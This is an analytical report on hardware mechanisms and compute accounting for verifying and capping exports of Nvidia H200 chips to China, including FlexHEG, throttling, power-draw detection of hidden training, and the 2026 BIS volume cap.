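*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main parts. A "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and everything else, and can inspect data and instructions passing in either direction. A sealed enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor, and erases their secret keys or destroys the chip if somebody breaks in. Whoever controls the rules could send updates, and a chip could stop working if its owner failed to install one within, say, three months.

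This design could fix the weakness in the licence budget. Guarantee processors on different chips could exchange signed records of their work, add up the computation used for each model, and block any operation that would take a model over the limit. A company with 100,000 H200s would still do 10^26 FLOP a month, but under a limit of 10^24 FLOP per model it would have to divide that work among at least a hundred models, each with at most a tenth of LongCat's training computation.

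The company might then try to get around the limit by combining models. It could train many specialists and send each question to the best one, or move the weights from the restricted chips to others and merge or fine-tune them there. Petrie and colleagues think that merging and fine-tuning elsewhere are unlikely to help a developer more than a tenfold increase in computation would, and they suggest setting limits low enough to allow for that. By that estimate, a seller worried about models at the level of 10^25 FLOP should set the limit at 10^24. A limit on training would also not cover a model that the company trained on Huawei chips and then ran on its H200s.

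Engineers have built only pieces of this. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, and other researchers have used the H100's existing security features to test a model without revealing it to the tester. Those features did not yet work across several chips at once, as a large training run would require. Petrie and Aarne suggest that replacing the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre would be one quick route, because a third party could do this without redesigning the AI chip.

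### Slowing the chip down

Another approach is to keep the chip running but slow it down when necessary. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated this on a model of Nvidia's older A100. They wanted to restrain a dangerous AI system, but the same controls could also enforce the terms of a sale to a foreign buyer.

Researchers restricted different parts of the chip's memory system and measured how much this slowed two stages of inference, reading the prompt and writing the answer. Cutting the number of slots in a shared memory store to an eighth slowed reading by 80 per cent and writing by only 3 per cent. Making the same store eight times slower to respond produced nearly the reverse pattern, slowing writing far more than reading. Each control needed at most about 10,000 extra storage circuits, which is negligible on a chip with billions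 of transistors. In the tests of prompt reading, the chip settled at its new speed in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

This is promising for a seller who wants to restrict training but leave chatbots alone. In training, as in reading a prompt, the chip handles many tokens at once, so a control that slows prompt reading would probably slow training too, though Ma and Forzani did not simulate training. The control would also slow software agents, which read a lot. After an 80 per cent cut in speed, 100,000 H200s would still do as much as 20,000 unrestricted ones, and could repeat Kimi K3's training run in five weeks.

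A permanent limit would make the H200 a slower chip, while a limit that applied only during forbidden work would require a reliable way to recognise that work. Training and inference use the same basic arithmetic, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a developer might disguise training as inference with a slowdown of about 20 per cent.

### How close are these limits to use?

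Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026. The table combines those ratings with the development times from the design papers.

| Mechanism | State in 2026 | Estimated time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing by firmware update | Published design | 3 to 6 months of development |
| Offline licensing in hardened chips | Needs research, no working prototype | 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 years to become widespread |
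| Fixed sets enforced by the chip | Speculative | No firm estimate |
| Bandwidth limits in the data centre's network | Near-term, with existing equipment | Lucid Computing planned a trial |
| FlexHEG built into leading chips | Designs and prototypes of parts | 1 to 4 years to add to new chips |
| Dynamic throttling | Simulated only | No estimate |

The estimate of 18 months to 4 years for hardened chips comes from CNAS's 2024 report, and Ansari was still quoting it two years later. If the leading companies had started when the report came out, the first of these chips could have been ready by mid-2025.

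Firmware licensing is the one mechanism a seller might add to the H200 itself. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has the necessary security features, though Petrie could not tell how much protected memory was left for recording used licences. The estimate of 3 to 6 months is rough because it relies on public information about the chips. A firmware lock would be the least secure version, and whether it could withstand a state that physically possesses the chips is a separate problem.

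Bandwidth limits in the network need no new chips, but someone has to install trusted equipment in the buyer's data centre and guard it with cameras and inspections. If the data centre were in Beijing, this would require the rival's consent.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips restricted by FlexHEG would displace older chips from frontier work 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts designing them. If Nvidia had started in December 2026, this would happen between mid-2030 and late 2034. A government could begin selling restricted chips sooner, one to four years after design work starts, but the buyer would still have all its older, unrestricted chips.

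### Would anyone buy the restricted chip?

A chip limited to small pods could still run chatbots, translate documents and write code, so the restriction might hardly matter to a company that mainly runs finished models (inference). A seller concerned only about very large training runs might accept such a chip, but the limit would not be enough for a seller concerned about a rival's overall AI capability, because inference also helps to build the next model.

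Restricting the H200 to inference would also remove much of its appeal, because its main advantage over the H20 is in training. The H20 costs $12,000, and the H200 has about 20 per cent more memory bandwidth, so buyers who valued an inference-only H200 purely by its bandwidth would pay about $14,400 for it. That is just over half the $27,000 they reportedly paid for the unrestricted version. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the H200's faster arithmetic would still help with long prompts.

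Selling a slower chip achieves much of the same effect without verification. Matching the arithmetic performance of 100,000 H200s takes about 660,000 H20s, which cost $7.9 billion instead of $2.7 billion. That roughly triples the cost of training, as Rahman's slow links do at 10^25 FLOP, and the seller needs no licences, inspectors or sealed boxes. Fixed sets have an advantage mainly for larger runs, where the penalty for slow links keeps rising. A manufacturer could also design a chip that was good at inference and very poor at training, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that owners could probably adapt some of today's inference chips for training without much effort. It estimates that better inference-only chips would take one to four years to develop.

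A list of approved programs might offer a better compromise. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign particular workloads as safe, and a FlexHEG chip would always run those. BIS's November rule already exempts recommendation systems, and a chip that ran only approved ones would be useful to an online shop but nearly useless to a frontier laboratory. But companies change these systems often, and a Chinese retailer would have to submit each new version to an American regulator. Many retailers would probably choose a Huawei chip instead, even if it were slower.

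The main advantage of a built-in limit over a slower chip is that the seller can change it later. When the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, it could do nothing about the roughly 1.5 million H20s that Chinese companies had already bought. If those chips had needed monthly licences, the government could have reduced how much computing they were allowed to do, and every buyer would have had to consider that risk before ordering.

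## Could metering show what the chips were used for?

Metering is less ambitious than a built-in limit. The seller leaves the chips unrestricted, keeps a reliable record of what they do, and uses the record to decide whether to sell more. Washington could approve a Chinese company's next order if the company had used its H200s for shopping recommendations, and refuse it if the company had used them for a very large training run.

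The usual name for this is compute accounting. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, define it as checking how much computation an operator used and whether its declared uses explain most of the total. There are four steps:

1. A counter on each chip, or a meter beside it, records how much work the chip has done.
2. The counter or meter signs its total with a secret key and sends it to an inspector, so that nobody can alter the figure on the way.
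3. The operator declares what the work was, such as which models it trained and how many tokens it served.
4. The inspector calculates how much computation the declared work needed, checks samples of it, and compares the sum with the metered total.

No government yet uses metering to check what chips were used for. Ansari points out that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

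Even measuring how much computing a chip has done is difficult. The H200 has counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari finds that on-chip metering fit for governance still needs research. One design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each tracking an allowance, and would use less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) also finds that today's chips offer little data an outsider can trust, and tests whether timing and memory delays could reveal how busy a chip is. Total computing is hard to estimate from outside because, as Baker and colleagues note, a chip may run at anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its top speed.

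### Shavit's stored snapshots

Many of these ideas go back to Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a 2022 language model. Shavit wrote it partly with export controls in mind. If the US and China could agree on permitted uses for controlled chips and verify compliance, they might be able to avoid or reverse some restrictions.

In Shavit's scheme, a chip's firmware takes snapshots at random moments of the part of the model in its memory. The operator stores each snapshot, and the firmware records its hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can recover the snapshot. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew it could swap in a harmless model just beforehand. The operator also keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. When an inspector picks a fingerprint, the operator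 has to produce a transcript that leads to the matching snapshot.

Repeating the whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so the inspector checks only a few pairs of consecutive saved copies of the model. For each pair, the inspector starts from the earlier copy, repeats the training steps in between and checks that the result nearly matches the later copy. An exact match is unlikely because the hardware introduces small random differences. To protect the operator's secrets, the inspector does this on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have vetted and cut off from outside networks.

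Inspectors would also visit a random sample of chips to check for tampering and hidden records. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and each takes a snapshot every ten days on average. Shavit calculates that inspectors would need about 770 chip inspections a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. They would need only 60 for a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, because it occupies more chips.

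Shavit left some hard problems unsolved. Researchers had already found ways to forge transcripts that passed an earlier version of the re-running test. Firmware also cannot easily distinguish model training from other work, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. If a company with 75,000 H200s could exempt a tenth of them, those 7,500 chips could, in 90 days, almost repeat Moonshot's Kimi K3 training run.

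Later proposals keep the basic idea but change what the inspector records. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme for customers to check a provider's work. It re-runs selected blocks of a computation in a secure enclave and allows for small rounding differences. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) moves the recording off the chip. The inspector hashes and timestamps all traffic into and out of a data centre, and the operator must later show that its declared work matches this record.

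### A ledger for 75,000 chips

Suppose a Chinese company owns 75,000 H200s, and an inspector draws up accounts for 90 days. At 40 per cent of top speed, the chips could do

75,000 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Entry | FLOP | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated capacity | 2.3 × 10^26 | 100% |
| Declared training | 0.5 × 10^26 | 22% |
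| Declared inference | 1.5 × 10^26 | 65% |
| Unexplained | 0.3 × 10^26 | 13% |

The inspector could conclude that these chips did not train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in that time, because training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the fleet's capacity. The declared training compute would be enough for about two models like Kimi K3. If the capacity estimate and the declarations are accurate, any hidden training run used no more than 0.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

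That is still slightly more than the estimated computation for Kimi K3, so the company could have trained a strong model in secret. But the missing work could also be thousands of small experiments, or time chips spent waiting for repairs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the inspector's aim as showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A seller worried about models like Kimi K3 could not show that here.

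Some of the gap might come from different ways of counting. Developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A counter would include the repeats, but a declaration based on the model's size would not. The first pass through the model accounts for about a third of the computation in training, so repeating it would add about 0.17 × 10^26 FLOP here. With a real counter, this could explain more than half of a gap this size.

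Without a counter, the capacity figure is a guess as well. If the chips averaged 35 per cent of top speed, the gap would almost vanish, and at 45 per cent it would double. Baker and colleagues describe one option, in which an inspector counts the hours each chip was active and assumes that the declared work ran very efficiently. This makes it harder for an operator to pass off hidden work as inefficiency, but it can penalise honest companies. If the inspector assumed 40 per cent of top speed and a company's inference ran at 20 per cent, the company could explain only half the chip time it had spent on inference.

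A company that wanted to cheat would probably declare 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP of inference so that its declared work matched the metered total. Baker and colleagues list several ways to inflate a declaration, including claiming the same job twice and submitting code padded with calculations that the chips never ran. Inspectors could search for duplicates and re-run samples, but padded code looks harder to catch. Re-running even 1 per cent of the declared work would occupy about 650 H200s for another 90 days.

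Inspectors can separately check a chip's use with their own electricity meter, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a meter could not rule out. The energy an operation uses depends partly on choices the operator controls, such as the number format and the values being multiplied. An operator can therefore do its declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for undeclared work.

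An analysis based on measurements from Nvidia's A100 put the upper bound on hidden work at 116 per cent of everything the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule constructed for the analysis hid at least 41 per cent. With the tightest restrictions on the operator and the most help for the inspector, the upper bound fell to 5.9 per cent.

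These percentages are shares of the chips' top speed. At that speed, the 75,000 H200s could do 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the H200 behaves like the A100, 5.9 per cent is about 0.34 × 10^26 FLOP. Even under the strictest conditions, then, a power meter could miss one hidden training run the size of Kimi K3's, though not two. At 41 per cent, the company could hide about ten.

### Recognising training from the outside

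Power readings may be better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. During training, a chip works backwards through the model to calculate adjustments to the weights, then applies them. Inference has neither step, so training and inference usually produce different patterns of power use.

Researchers tested this in several ways in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and memory use, taken once a second on nine types of chip (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*). Kimpson also put a probe on one H200 but looked for anything unlike earlier recordings of permitted work (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*). Kimpson, Baker and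 Graham simulated a meter on a whole data centre (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*).

| Test | Main result | Result under the hardest conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, built-in readings | 98.2% accuracy | Caught 43–87% of training under the hardest unfamiliar disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, probe on one H200 | 97% accuracy | Caught 48–88% under the hardest disguise, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
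| Kimpson, comparison with permitted work | Caught at least 99.9% of training, including five disguises | Missed disguised training entirely when the reference recordings were faulty |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated data centre | Caught at least 96% of undisguised training | Caught at least 87% of disguised runs over a day |

These are good results for such simple measurements, but an inspector of 75,000 chips would need greater accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the non-training samples as training. If 49,000 chips were doing inference at once, that rate would produce about 1,500 false alarms. The inspector would have to look for chips that were flagged repeatedly, or for large groups flagged together.

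Disguising training also makes it less efficient. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. In the data-centre study, the best disguise varied the amount of work in each training step. This did not slow the chips, but in small-scale tests, training an equally good model took 93 to 267 per cent more computation. If the same increase applied to large models, the unexplained 0.3 × 10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to only about 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of undisguised training, around the size of Meituan's LongCat run.

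The reliability of metering depends largely on who controls the measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator's software could fake the chip's built-in readings or replay old ones. An external probe avoids this, but somebody has to install and guard it. Kimpson found that the reference recordings are another weakness. Adding 18 samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm level made one way of disguising training undetectable, and the system gave no sign that anything was wrong. An inspector recording "permitted work" in the buyer's own data centre would therefore have to be sure that the buyer was not secretly training a model at the time.

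### When models learn from their own outputs

Even a perfect classifier could mislead the inspector, because companies increasingly use inference to build models. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes into generating attempts at problems, which looks the same on a chip as running a model to answer customers' queries.

Suppose a third of the inference in the ledger produced training material for the company's next model. The company would then have used 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP to develop new models, instead of the declared 0.5 × 10^26. The classifier would correctly label the extra work as inference, and the company's declaration would be accurate but incomplete.

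The weight updates are still detectable in principle. Rahman and Tajdari tested programs that kept training a model while it did inference, and others that hid a little training among a lot of inference. Their first classifier caught only 52 to 60 per cent of this training. Improved versions caught 87 to 100 per cent, even with disguises they had not been trained on. But a company could generate the attempts on its H200s and do the updates on chips outside the ledger.

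Reinforcement learning also weakens the re-running checks. Shavit suggested that operators commit to their training data before a run begins, so they could not invent a transcript afterwards. This does not work when the model produces the data as it learns. Putting the data in a random order, another defence against forgery, fails for the same reason. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the operator generated the data, which is harder than checking a fixed list.

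Tracking outputs might help, because answers for customers have to leave the data centre. A record of outgoing traffic could expose a company that declared that it was running a popular chatbot but sent out very little text. The company could get round this by sending text to its own servers elsewhere. The inspector would need billing records as well as meters to tell real customers from fake ones.

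A cautious seller could count all the inference as possible model development, but it would then learn little more from the ledger than it could work out from the number of chips.

### Getting more from the same computation

Even an accurate count of training FLOP is an imperfect guide to capability, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect this to make any fixed threshold out of date. Suppose the company uses 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP for training every quarter, and after a year its methods are twice as efficient. The ledger would show the same total each quarter, although the old methods would need 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP to match the latest quarter's training.

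Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with about a twentieth of the computation used to train Grok 4, which shows how large the discrepancy can be. If Moonshot also distilled an American model, a ledger of its chips would leave out the computation used to train that model.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better algorithms. AI companies already use it to decide when to test their own models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's policy at the time called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one.

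These companies know how efficient their algorithms are, but a foreign inspector can't tell from a FLOP count. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose using capability tests to revise the threshold whenever a model matches an earlier one with less computation. Anyone can test an openly published model such as Kimi K3, but if a company kept its best model private, the seller would need access to the model as well as the meter.

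### Totals without trade secrets

A buyer would worry about what the records revealed. Even from quarterly totals, a foreign government could infer when a company was preparing a new model and how much its customers used the old one. The weights and training data are more sensitive, which is why the operator in Shavit's proposal hands over only hashes at first and later reveals the originals inside the trusted cluster.

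Power readings pose a security risk even though they contain neither weights nor data. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers recovered a model's design and weights from chips' physical signals. A probe that checks for hidden training could therefore also be used for spying. A probe that takes measurements less often would presumably reveal less, and it might be good enough, since Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one in every 256 measurements.

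Zero-knowledge proofs could in theory solve the problem, because they use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses them to show that a company followed agreed rules when it fine-tuned a model. The inspector sees hashes, budgets and, where necessary, rough counts, but not the training examples. This is close to ideal for a seller that wants to know the total but has no right to the content.

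Such proofs are far from ready for large training runs. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) finds that even the most efficient general-purpose systems cannot handle training a whole model without significant optimisation. It also notes that the proofs can hide the data and weights but not the training method, which is often a trade secret too. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes early prototypes and treats proof of how much computation went into a model as a longer-term goal.

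### What a seller could do with the record

Suppose Washington had decided to let this company use up to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP a year for training. The first ledger shows half of that after 90 days, so the company is on course to reach the limit by day 180. Washington has about three months to refuse further sales or, if the chips need licences to run, to withhold the next licences. If it does nothing and the company continues at this rate, the meters will have recorded about twice the limit by the end of the year.

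The ledger also measures use rather than uplift, because no meter can show what training the company would have done without the H200s.

The timing of the ledgers also matters, because the seller cannot take back a model that the company has already trained. The Commerce Department approved sales of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to China in about six months, enough time for only two quarterly ledgers. To learn much from metering before approving large sales, Washington would have to approve a small batch and wait for the ledgers before deciding on the next.

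## Does a limit on the number of chips bound the gain?

A volume cap depends less on on-chip verification than a usage limit or a meter does. If the seller caps sales at 100,000 chips, the buyer gains at most 100,000 chips' worth of computing power, whatever it does with them. Verification is then needed mainly to make sure that no uncounted chips arrive as well. The US rule that opened the Chinese market to the H200 already includes such a cap.

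### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to review applications to sell advanced AI chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would normally refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with less than 21,000 units of total processing performance and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 is below both limits, and its B300 exceeds both. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip to fit these limits, as it designed the H20 to fit earlier ones.

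The cap works by comparing Chinese and American sales of the same chip:

performance exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% of performance shipped to customers in the United States for use there.

The American total covers the period from when the chip first went on sale to the date of the application. For a single model, counting performance is equivalent to counting chips. The American total seems to include chips that Chinese companies rent in American data centres, because the test is where the chips are, not who uses them.

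The exporter must also meet several other conditions:

- **Supply.** The exports must not delay any American order for advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test a sample from every shipment there, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states.
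- **End users.** No military, military-intelligence or weapons user may have the chips or reach them over a network. The buyer must describe how it screens its customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and several other countries.
- **Models.** A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone the licence does not cover, unless BIS agrees.
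- **Security.** The exporter must describe the physical security at the buyer's site.

Because of the testing condition, the chips TSMC makes in Taiwan go to the United States before going to the buyer. The US government collects its 25 per cent as a tariff when they enter the country.

The condition on models is the only one that covers what the chips produce. Read literally, it would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing the weights of a model it trained on licensed H200s, because anyone could then download them. On-chip checks cannot identify a model, so BIS would have to enforce this condition some other way.

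None of the conditions requires an on-chip check. The laboratory examines the chips only before export. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" parts of what exporters certify by any method it considers appropriate, so it could use on-chip checks but doesn't have to. IAPS doubts that exporters can confirm much once the chips are in China.

Paperwork may be good enough to verify the cap itself. Nvidia knows how many H200s it has shipped to each country, and an auditor could compare its records with customs data. The count would be too low only if chips also reach China by routes that Nvidia's records do not show.

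### What Washington approved and what arrived

On 19 November 2026, the public learned how BIS had used the rule. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The figures come from a BIS summary dated 11 May, which lists 21 approved applications (J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026)). The figures cover the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

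BIS could not have approved every request without breaking its own cap, though some requests may have overlapped. Selling 3.44 million chips to China would require American sales of about 6.9 million, and IAPS estimates those sales at a little under two million. The approvals come within about 1 per cent of the 890,000-chip ceiling that IAPS calculated. If that estimate is right, BIS had approved nearly the whole allowance within four months of publishing the rule.

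A second limit allows each approved company up to 75,000 chips, according to Quartz (2026), citing Reuters. Alibaba received approval for that number. Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000, so the limit apparently does not apply to a corporate group as a whole. Nvidia had asked in December 2025 to send Tencent 445,000.

A per-company limit restricts the size of the largest training run more than it restricts the country's total supply of chips. A single company with 75,000 H200s could not match Grok 4's training run in 90 days, but twelve such companies would have 900,000 chips in total. A cloud company could also rent its share to a developer that had used up its own, provided the developer was on the list of remote users.

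An approval is also not a delivery. The figures for the later stages come from different sources and do not obviously agree:

| Stage | Chips | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 3.44 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Approved by Washington | 880,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Reported in storage in Hong Kong | 600,000 | Early November 2026 |
| Beijing's own reported limit | Under 200,000 | July 2026 |
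| Implied by Nvidia's licensed sales | About 90,000 | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| Reported at several internet companies | About 10,000 each | By early November 2026 |

The smallest figures are consistent with each other. AsiaOne reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter. At $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips, or fewer if Nvidia charged more. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a mainland university agreed in October to pay 437,350 yuan (roughly $67,000) each for two H200s, though a university buying two cards in a shortage presumably pays far more than Tencent does. If "several" companies means five to eight, they hold 50,000 to 80,000 chips between them.

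The Hong Kong figure is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's licensed sales. It comes from two unnamed people cited in a Reuters story, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Most of them could not have arrived much earlier either, because on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called the quantity shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong "trivial", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

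Most likely, Nvidia had moved the chips but not yet booked most of them as sales, perhaps because the buyers had not accepted delivery. The figure of 600,000 is plausible, since Nvidia had an estimated 950,000 H200s in stock in March, and 600,000 plus 89,000 is still below the number BIS had approved. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which cannot power them. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 600,000 chips would need 900 megawatts. But the two sources could also have been wrong, or have counted chips that Nvidia was only planning to send.

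On this reading, tens of thousands of licensed H200s were in use on the mainland by November, and Beijing was holding back several hundred thousand more at the border. The Information reported in July that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference.

So the small number of deliveries is poor evidence that the American cap works. If Beijing changed its mind, the chips in Hong Kong could reach Shenzhen by lorry the same day. Nvidia's decision in November to stop shipping would prevent this only if Nvidia still controlled the chips. A location check is too coarse to detect the move, since Shenzhen borders Hong Kong. But the number of replies to the check's challenges could show how many of the chips were switched on, because a chip in a crate cannot reply.

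### When does a sale leave the rival no stronger?

A rival's computing power is the sum of four supplies:

total = domestic chips + licensed chips + smuggled chips + rented chips.

A sale increases the second. It leaves the rival no stronger only if the other three shrink by at least as much, and only if they shrink because of the sale:

licensed chips ≤ fall in domestic + fall in smuggled + fall in rented.

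The table illustrates this with invented figures, in millions of H200 equivalents. The licensed sale is about the size of the one BIS approved.

| Case | Domestic | Licensed | Smuggled | Rented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.70 |
| Sale, and smuggling halves | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.38 |
| Sale, and smuggling and renting end | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 1.88 |
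| No sale, and smuggling halves | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.50 |

If the sale goes ahead and smuggling halves, the rival ends up with 40 per cent more computing power than it would have without the sale. Even if smuggling and renting stopped, it would have about 11 per cent more. The sale would add nothing to the rival's total only if it also reduced the rival's own production by 180,000 chips.

The last row matters because a government can fight smuggling without allowing the sale. The Chip Security Act would require checks on chips exported to Malaysia or Singapore whether or not Nvidia sells H200s to Beijing. If those checks alone would halve smuggling, the fair comparison is between 2.38 and 1.50, and the sale makes the rival 59 per cent stronger. The reduction of 200,000 smuggled chips would not be a benefit of the sale, because the checks would have achieved it anyway.

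Legal sales could reduce smuggling on their own if they undercut smugglers' prices. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. A company that could buy the same chips from Nvidia for $27,000 each would have little reason to pay that. But servers with Blackwell chips, which the US still bans, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan, and legal H200s would do less to reduce demand for those.

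Beijing could also agree to help catch smugglers in return for the sale, and the fall in smuggling would then count. Domestic output is the least likely of the three to shrink, at least while Huawei can sell every AI chip it makes.

It helps to express all this as a displacement rate, the share of licensed chips that replace other chips the rival would have used:

uplift = licensed chips × (1 − displacement rate).

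Suppose the seller would accept a 10 per cent increase over the 1.7 million chips in the first row, or 170,000 more. If none of the licensed chips replace smuggled or rented ones, it can sell 170,000. If half do, it can sell 340,000. It could sell 880,000 only if about 710,000 of them, just over 80 per cent, replaced smuggled or rented chips, and in this example the rival has only 700,000 of those.

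A cautious seller that does not know the displacement rate can assume the rate is zero and set the cap at the largest increase it would accept. If some of the chips replace chips the rival would have had anyway, the rival gains less than the seller allowed for. Neither metering nor built-in limits give the seller such a simple upper bound on the gain.

A limit on the number of chips bounds only computing power. A company with better methods can still build a better model from the same chips, as Moonshot showed with Kimi K3. The sale might also increase the supply of smuggled chips, because a visitor to a data centre cannot tell a smuggled H200 from a licensed one by looking. According to J News Network, the committee noted in its summary of the licence records that public reports had raised questions about the risk of diversion at three firms named in several of Nvidia's applications. One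 was the Beijing server maker Maginfra, which had permission to buy H200s, according to The Standard's *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips*. The questions do not show that any of the firms smuggled chips.

On-chip verification could help here, even though it cannot measure uplift. If the seller kept a register of each licensed chip's public key, an inspector could challenge every chip in the building to prove that it holds the matching secret key. This would reveal any H200 that was unregistered or registered to another buyer. The check works only on chips the inspector can reach, so a company would presumably keep its smuggled ones somewhere else.

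### Yearly sales and the accumulated stock

Chips last for years, so a cap on yearly sales lets the buyer build up a stock much larger than the cap. Suppose the seller allows 200,000 H200s a year and each works for five years. The buyer has 200,000 after the first year, 600,000 after the third and a million after the fifth. The stock then stays at a million, because old chips wear out as fast as new ones arrive. A single sale of 880,000 would give the buyer more chips at first, but the stock from yearly sales would overtake it in the fifth year, and the yearly sales would continue after the single batch had worn out.

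The January rule avoids this problem by limiting the total exported since the chip went on sale, so a worn-out H200 does not make room for another. This is stricter than limiting the number in use, and easier to enforce, because the seller never has to confirm that an old chip has gone out of use. A chip that stops answering challenges may have failed, or its owner may have disconnected it and kept it running. To limit the number in use, the seller would need to see the old chips destroyed, or to have sold chips that stop working without fresh licences.

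A cumulative ceiling can rise but never falls. If American customers buy another 400,000 H200s, the Chinese allowance grows by 200,000. These increases should matter less as American companies stop buying H200s in favor of newer chips.

The larger risk is that Washington approves sales of the next model. If BIS applied the same formula to the B300, China could immediately buy half as many as American customers had bought since the chip's launch. A B300 does arithmetic about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, so 880,000 of them could do as much as two million H200s. Within eight months in 2025, Washington went from stopping sales of the H20 to agreeing to allow the much faster H200. The H200 looked like a reasonable concession because Nvidia had better chips. Blackwell chips such as the B300 will look like one too when Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips are common.

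The American government also has a financial reason to raise the cap. At $27,000 each, 880,000 H200s would cost about $24 billion, and the government's 25 per cent share would be nearly $6 billion. The cap is easy to raise, but lowering it later would not affect chips already sold.

### What should the cap count?

A cap on one chip model does not limit how many other chips a rival can buy. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne. These cards are less powerful than the H200 and comply with the export rules, so they do not count towards the H200 cap. The companies have ordered more than three times as many of them as BIS has approved H200s.

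A single cap on total computing power would include such cards, but its effect would depend on how computing power is measured. BIS's measure of processing performance counts arithmetic and ignores memory bandwidth, which inference depends on. A buyer could have 6.6 H20s for the same arithmetic as one H200, and together they would have about five and a half times its memory bandwidth. A company that wanted to run agents would therefore fill its allowance with H20s. The January rule limits the bandwidth of each chip, but the 50 per cent ceiling does not count total bandwidth. A better design would set one ceiling for total arithmetic and another for total bandwidth, and count every exported AI chip towards both.

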